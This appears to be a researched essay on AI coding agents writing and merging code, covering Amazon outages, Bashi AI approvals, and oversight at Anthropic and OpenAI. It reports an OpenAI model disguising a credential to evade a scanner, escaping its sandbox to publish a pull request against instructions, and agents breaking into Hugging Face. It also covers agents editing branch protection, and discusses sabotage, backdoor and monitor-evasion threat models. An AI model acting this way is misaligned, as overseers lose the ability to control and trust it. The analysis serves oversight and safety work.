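In March 2026, the dispute extended to Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents within a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among its characteristics. The note also reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that Amazon deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting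 to discuss it.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the same denial.

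Some of this disagreement may come from what each side counted. Amazon's answer covers a few outages in one week, whereas, according to Roytburg, the pattern in the original document went back to the third quarter of 2025. An "AI-assisted change" could also be a change that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice. Without the incident reports, outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed to more than one of the earlier failures.

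The facts about the sign-off rule are also unclear. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before deploying a change. If that rule applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI, Amazon could have tightened its approvals and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. But that wouldn't explain why the briefing note referred specifically to AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times may have reported a proposal that Amazon later dropped, or Amazon's denial may be narrower than it sounds.

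### Merging code and acting on production

The incidents at Bashi AI and Amazon call for different protections. At Bashi AI, agents merged code, which CI can check before it reaches customers and a team can usually revert.

Kiro reportedly acted on production directly. Branch protection doesn't apply to such a command, however strict the approval rule is. There may also be no earlier version to restore with a revert. The team has to rebuild what the agent deleted and recover any data from backups. Only limiting what the agent can reach, or requiring a person to allow the action first, would have stopped it.

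In the March incident that Amazon acknowledges, the AI tool apparently only gave advice, which an engineer acted on. Taking permissions away from the tool wouldn't have helped, but keeping the wiki up to date or limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread might have.

### Remedies and their costs

Manji proposes several remedies for the approval problem, but Bashi AI hadn't yet tried most of them. The company's agents were still using his account three days after the study ended, though it planned to change this before the audit.

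One remedy is to give agents their own accounts, so that the history shows which changes and comments came from an agent. Separate accounts alone don't fix the approval rule, because on GitHub an account that can open a pull request can also submit reviews, and Copilot can now give approvals that count. The team also needs to require approval from code owners who are all people, as Anthropic recommends.

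Someone then has to approve the pull requests. Manji's account approved 86 in 2.7 weeks, or about 32 a week. If he spent ten minutes of his own time on each, he would need more than five hours a week. Faster approvals would take less time but give less protection.

Giving agents a separate account can create a new gap in review. When Manji's agents opened pull requests through his account, GitHub wouldn't let him approve them because he counted as the author, so 185 of the 263 merges needed an engineer's approval. If the agents had their own account, he could approve work he had assigned them. GitHub blocks this for Copilot, but a team using another agent may need to set a similar rule itself.

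Agents also shouldn't be able to change the rules they work under. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. Written instructions are a poor substitute for removing the permission. In August, one of his agents merged two pull requests despite an explicit instruction to do research and take no action. By October, only 3 of the 45 standing corrections in his agents' memory files had a technical mechanism behind them, and 7 had a partial one. The rest relied on a later session reading the text and following it.

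Agents with narrower permissions have to wait for people. If only people can suspend branch protection, an urgent security fix at night needs someone awake to suspend it. An agent without access to live systems is also less useful for finding out why they failed. Claude could trace the crashes of Anthropic's training jobs because an engineer had given it such access. A team can reduce both problems by letting agents read logs and measurements but not change anything, and by granting further access for one task at a time.

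A record of who decided would have settled the question about the 71 approvals. Manji warns that agents mustn't be able to write this record, because then it would be no better than the approvals it is meant to explain. It has to come through something only the person controls, such as an account whose credentials no agent has. The team should also agree on what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not necessarily that the engineer had read every line.

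Keeping such a record requires a person's attention for every change, sometimes more than once. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the pull request had changed after it was approved. In 29 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The engineer who used review agents said that reapproving an otherwise unchanged pull request takes almost no effort and adds little. If people have to do it often, they may get used to approving without looking, and a recorded approval would then not show that the person had thought about the change.

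After the December incident, Amazon began requiring peer review for production access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without such a review, with or without AI. A colleague who sees that an agent is about to delete an environment can ask whether there is a backup.

This review is slowest when speed matters most. If the shop's checkout fails at three in the morning, the engineer on call has to wake a colleague while customers give up on their orders. CC8.1 allows for emergencies, so a company can let one person act and have a colleague review it afterwards. But such exceptions can quickly become routine. In the first five days of Bashi AI's approval rule, 17 merges broke it, 16 of them under the emergency procedure. The Stack also notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer. If an agent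 can give the second approval through a colleague's account, the review has the same weakness as Bashi AI's 71 approvals, and there may be no time to correct a mistake.

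## What is at stake when an AI laboratory's agents write the laboratory's own code?

When the online shop merges a faulty change to its discount codes, customers pay the wrong price and the shop soon sees the effect in its takings. Customers of AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI also notice when a chat service breaks. But a laboratory also uses its code to train new models, test them and monitor what they do. A fault there may cause no error or complaint, and may only make the next model slightly worse or make it look better than it is.

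Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two candidate models. It runs each one on 1,000 coding tasks and counts how often the model tampers with the tests. An agent tidies up the program that reads the results, and the new version silently skips runs that are too long for its memory limit. For each model, it reads 900 short runs and skips 100 long ones.

| | Tampering in short runs | Tampering in long runs | True rate | Rate the faulty program reports |
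|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 18 of 900 | 2 of 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Candidate B | 9 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The laboratory picks B, which tampers more often. Nobody reverts the agent's change, because nothing seems wrong. If an engineer finds the fault months later, reverting the change will fix the program but not the model, and by then B may be writing code for the laboratory itself.

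Safeguards can fail unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that lasted eleven months. A revert rate would not have revealed it, whatever its cause.

### Mistakes, gaming and sabotage

The agent could have skipped the long runs for three reasons. It may have made an honest mistake about memory. It may have gamed its objective, for example by dropping the runs that crashed the program because its task was to stop the crashes. Or it may have acted against the laboratory's wishes, to keep the tampering hidden. The changed lines could be identical in all three cases, but the laboratory should expect different behaviour from the agent afterwards. Honest mistakes can turn up anywhere, while gaming turns up where the checks are weak. An agent with something to hide can behave well until it sees a good opportunity,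 so a long clean record is weak evidence that it can be trusted.

Honest mistakes by coding agents are well documented. In 2026, a team of seven at Anthropic replaced Git, the standard tool for storing code and its history, with a system called Scion. Claude wrote most of Scion's code. According to Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026), Claude sometimes wrote slow brute-force code where an existing tool would have worked, or added excessive checks. Engineers who knew the design corrected these mistakes.

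Gaming is also well documented, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem. It tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers, and when a scanner blocked the attempt, it disguised a credential to get past the scanner. Its comments to the user described this openly. Gaming matters more at a laboratory than at the shop because training rewards whatever the grading program counts as success. If that program accepts a cheat, the next model may learn to cheat more.

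The evidence that models act against their developers' wishes comes largely from staged tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The simulations show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work. Outside simulations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. The models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. None of these cases involved an agent deliberately spoiling the training of a later model.

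### An agent that published its results

OpenAI had the same internal model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training). Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened the pull request in the public repository.

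An agent given two conflicting instructions could choose the wrong one by honest mistake. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember better helped. But forgetting doesn't explain why an agent would spend an hour getting past a barrier.

OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating. The leak did no obvious harm, but a training improvement had passed from one laboratory's agent to another's without anyone at OpenAI deciding to share it, and OpenAI could not undo the disclosure.

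OpenAI paused access to the model. Many existing controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The company therefore added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to review what happened and decide whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

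OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the outcome was partly luck. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the share of misbehaviour the safeguards caught, and notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

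OpenAI then restored limited access, and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. In August, it paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend.

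### Thirty thousand merges a day

At Anthropic, the number of changes alone makes checking hard. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, an October 2026 post about Scion, Anthropic reports that its merges per day had grown more than tenfold. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes each, reviewing 30,000 merges would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 300 engineers.

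The Scion team still reviews Claude's changes, but its engineers now consider what each change is meant to do instead of reading every line. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* adds that the company's review tool can distinguish changes to comments from changes to sensitive logic. Anthropic's Claude Code team likewise requires human approval only for its riskier changes.

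Anthropic can still have people approve a large number of changes when it chooses to. In a two-week sprint in August, Claude wrote more than 3,000 changes to speed up claude.ai and the desktop app. Engineers approved every one, and the company reports no customer-facing incident or rollback, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). That is a good result for product code, where speed is easy to measure and customers notice failures. But a program that silently skipped test runs would also have caused no customer-facing incident or rollback.

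Thousands of changes now merge in parallel, and a queue that locks the whole codebase for each one can't keep up. Anthropic therefore has Claude repair conflicts and concentrates on testing between merge and deployment, which protects customers. But research code may not have a deployment step. A training job that takes the latest version of the main codebase could use a change before the tests have finished, so a laboratory that tests after merging also has to keep untested code out of its training jobs.

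In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured, so the 26% isn't the share of changes that merge without review. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for this figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own role, that would affect the result.

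In August, around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor there checks every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures don't measure how much the monitors miss. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic warned in an October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may fail to detect subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

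### When the reviewer is a copy of the author

Because so few people read the changes, much depends on reviews by AI. At Anthropic, Claude often reviews code that Claude wrote. Critics object that the same model, or a closely related one, may share the author's gaps in knowledge. The author has usually checked its work before submitting it, so the remaining faults are ones it missed, and a copy may be especially likely to miss them too.

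Suppose a model's changes contain 100 faults. Eighty are slips, and a fresh copy of the model catches nine in ten of them. The copy catches none of the other 20, because they come from something the model always gets wrong, such as treating very long runs as corrupt files that are safe to skip.

| Checks | Slips left | Shared faults left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| one review by a copy | 8 | 20 | 28 |
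| two reviews by copies | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| one review by a copy, then an unrelated check that catches half of all faults | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The unrelated check catches far fewer slips than the copy, but adding it helps more than adding a second copy, because the 20 shared faults remain however many copies review the code. Sabotage would be worse still, because a copy might recognise the fault and have the same reason as the author to hide it.

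The real share of such faults could be large or small. Anthropic has published encouraging results from its review agents, which found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. One agent flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the agents are presumably finding many of Claude's own mistakes. But the 1% figure measures false alarms, not faults that author and reviewer both missed. A laboratory could estimate those by having two models review their own and each other's changes, then comparing the results with faults that people discover later.

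Having a different model review the code is a partial remedy. The reviewer's training may cover things that the training of the model that wrote the code did not, and the two models are less likely to share a hidden objective. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code, so they will have some gaps in common. A laboratory may also be reluctant to show its training code to a competitor's model. It could use one of its own older models instead, but that model may be too weak to follow the newer model's work.

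Tests that don't depend on a model's judgement are often better. In the example of the skipped runs, an invariant requiring the number of runs scored to equal the number that took place would be enough. The laboratory could also include ten long transcripts known to contain tampering and require the program to flag all ten, much as mutation testing plants faults in code to check that the tests catch them. Scion's developers used simulation and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. These methods work less well for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a set of training data will make a model more honest.

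Anthropic's search for further security incidents shows how simple checks can be combined with review by a model. According to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on an agent and missed a set of transcripts from models that had internet access. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for plain signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The second search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

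People can also review the most sensitive code, such as grading programs, monitors and access rules. If one in a hundred of Anthropic's 30,000 daily changes affected such code and each took 20 minutes to review, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, or the work of about a dozen engineers. That seems affordable for code that determines how a company judges its models. But the company has to know which code is sensitive, and it might overlook a small program that reads test results. Review may also add little if the person reads only the changed lines. One of the engineers Manji surveyed thought this was the case when they "read the diff on its own, like a model would".

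### Anthropic's own assessment of the risk

Anthropic publishes assessments of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed eight ways this could happen. Four are particularly relevant to agents that write its code and prepare its data:

- An agent does safety research slightly worse than it could, across many tasks.
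- It sabotages one particular piece of safety research.
- It leaves a hidden way in, called a backdoor, for a later model to use.
- It corrupts the data that a later model learns from.

The first would be especially hard to find through reverts, because no single change need be bad enough to undo.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low" for the models of summer 2025, and Anthropic gave the same rating in February 2026. In August, it raised the rating to "low". The company said the main reason was greater uncertainty after the incidents in its security tests, though it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

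Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives two reasons for the new rating. The first is that Anthropic's models probably aren't dangerous. The company considers it unlikely that they have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't discovered. The second is that its safeguards, including pull request reviews, would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less confident about this second reason. It considers the safeguards "likely" to work against a model that misbehaves only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to work against one with hidden, pervasive misalignment.

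The "low" rating therefore depends heavily on Anthropic being right that its models are well behaved. Much of the evidence for that comes from tests, and Claude now writes most of the company's code. If a fault like the one that skipped long runs got into those tests, the risk assessment would be wrong too. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed this part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it calls relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the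 risk is low. For this review, METR could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from what Anthropic had written, but it didn't inspect Anthropic's code or monitors.

The merge counts, the 26% and the monitoring results all come from Anthropic itself. GitLab repeats the merge figures, but it works with Anthropic on source control. OpenAI's account also relies mostly on its own reporting, although anyone can look up the pull request its agent opened and the later submissions that cite it.

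Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees' access. Even limited outside scrutiny has already helped, since Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed, and with them the fourth incident, while gathering material to share with METR.
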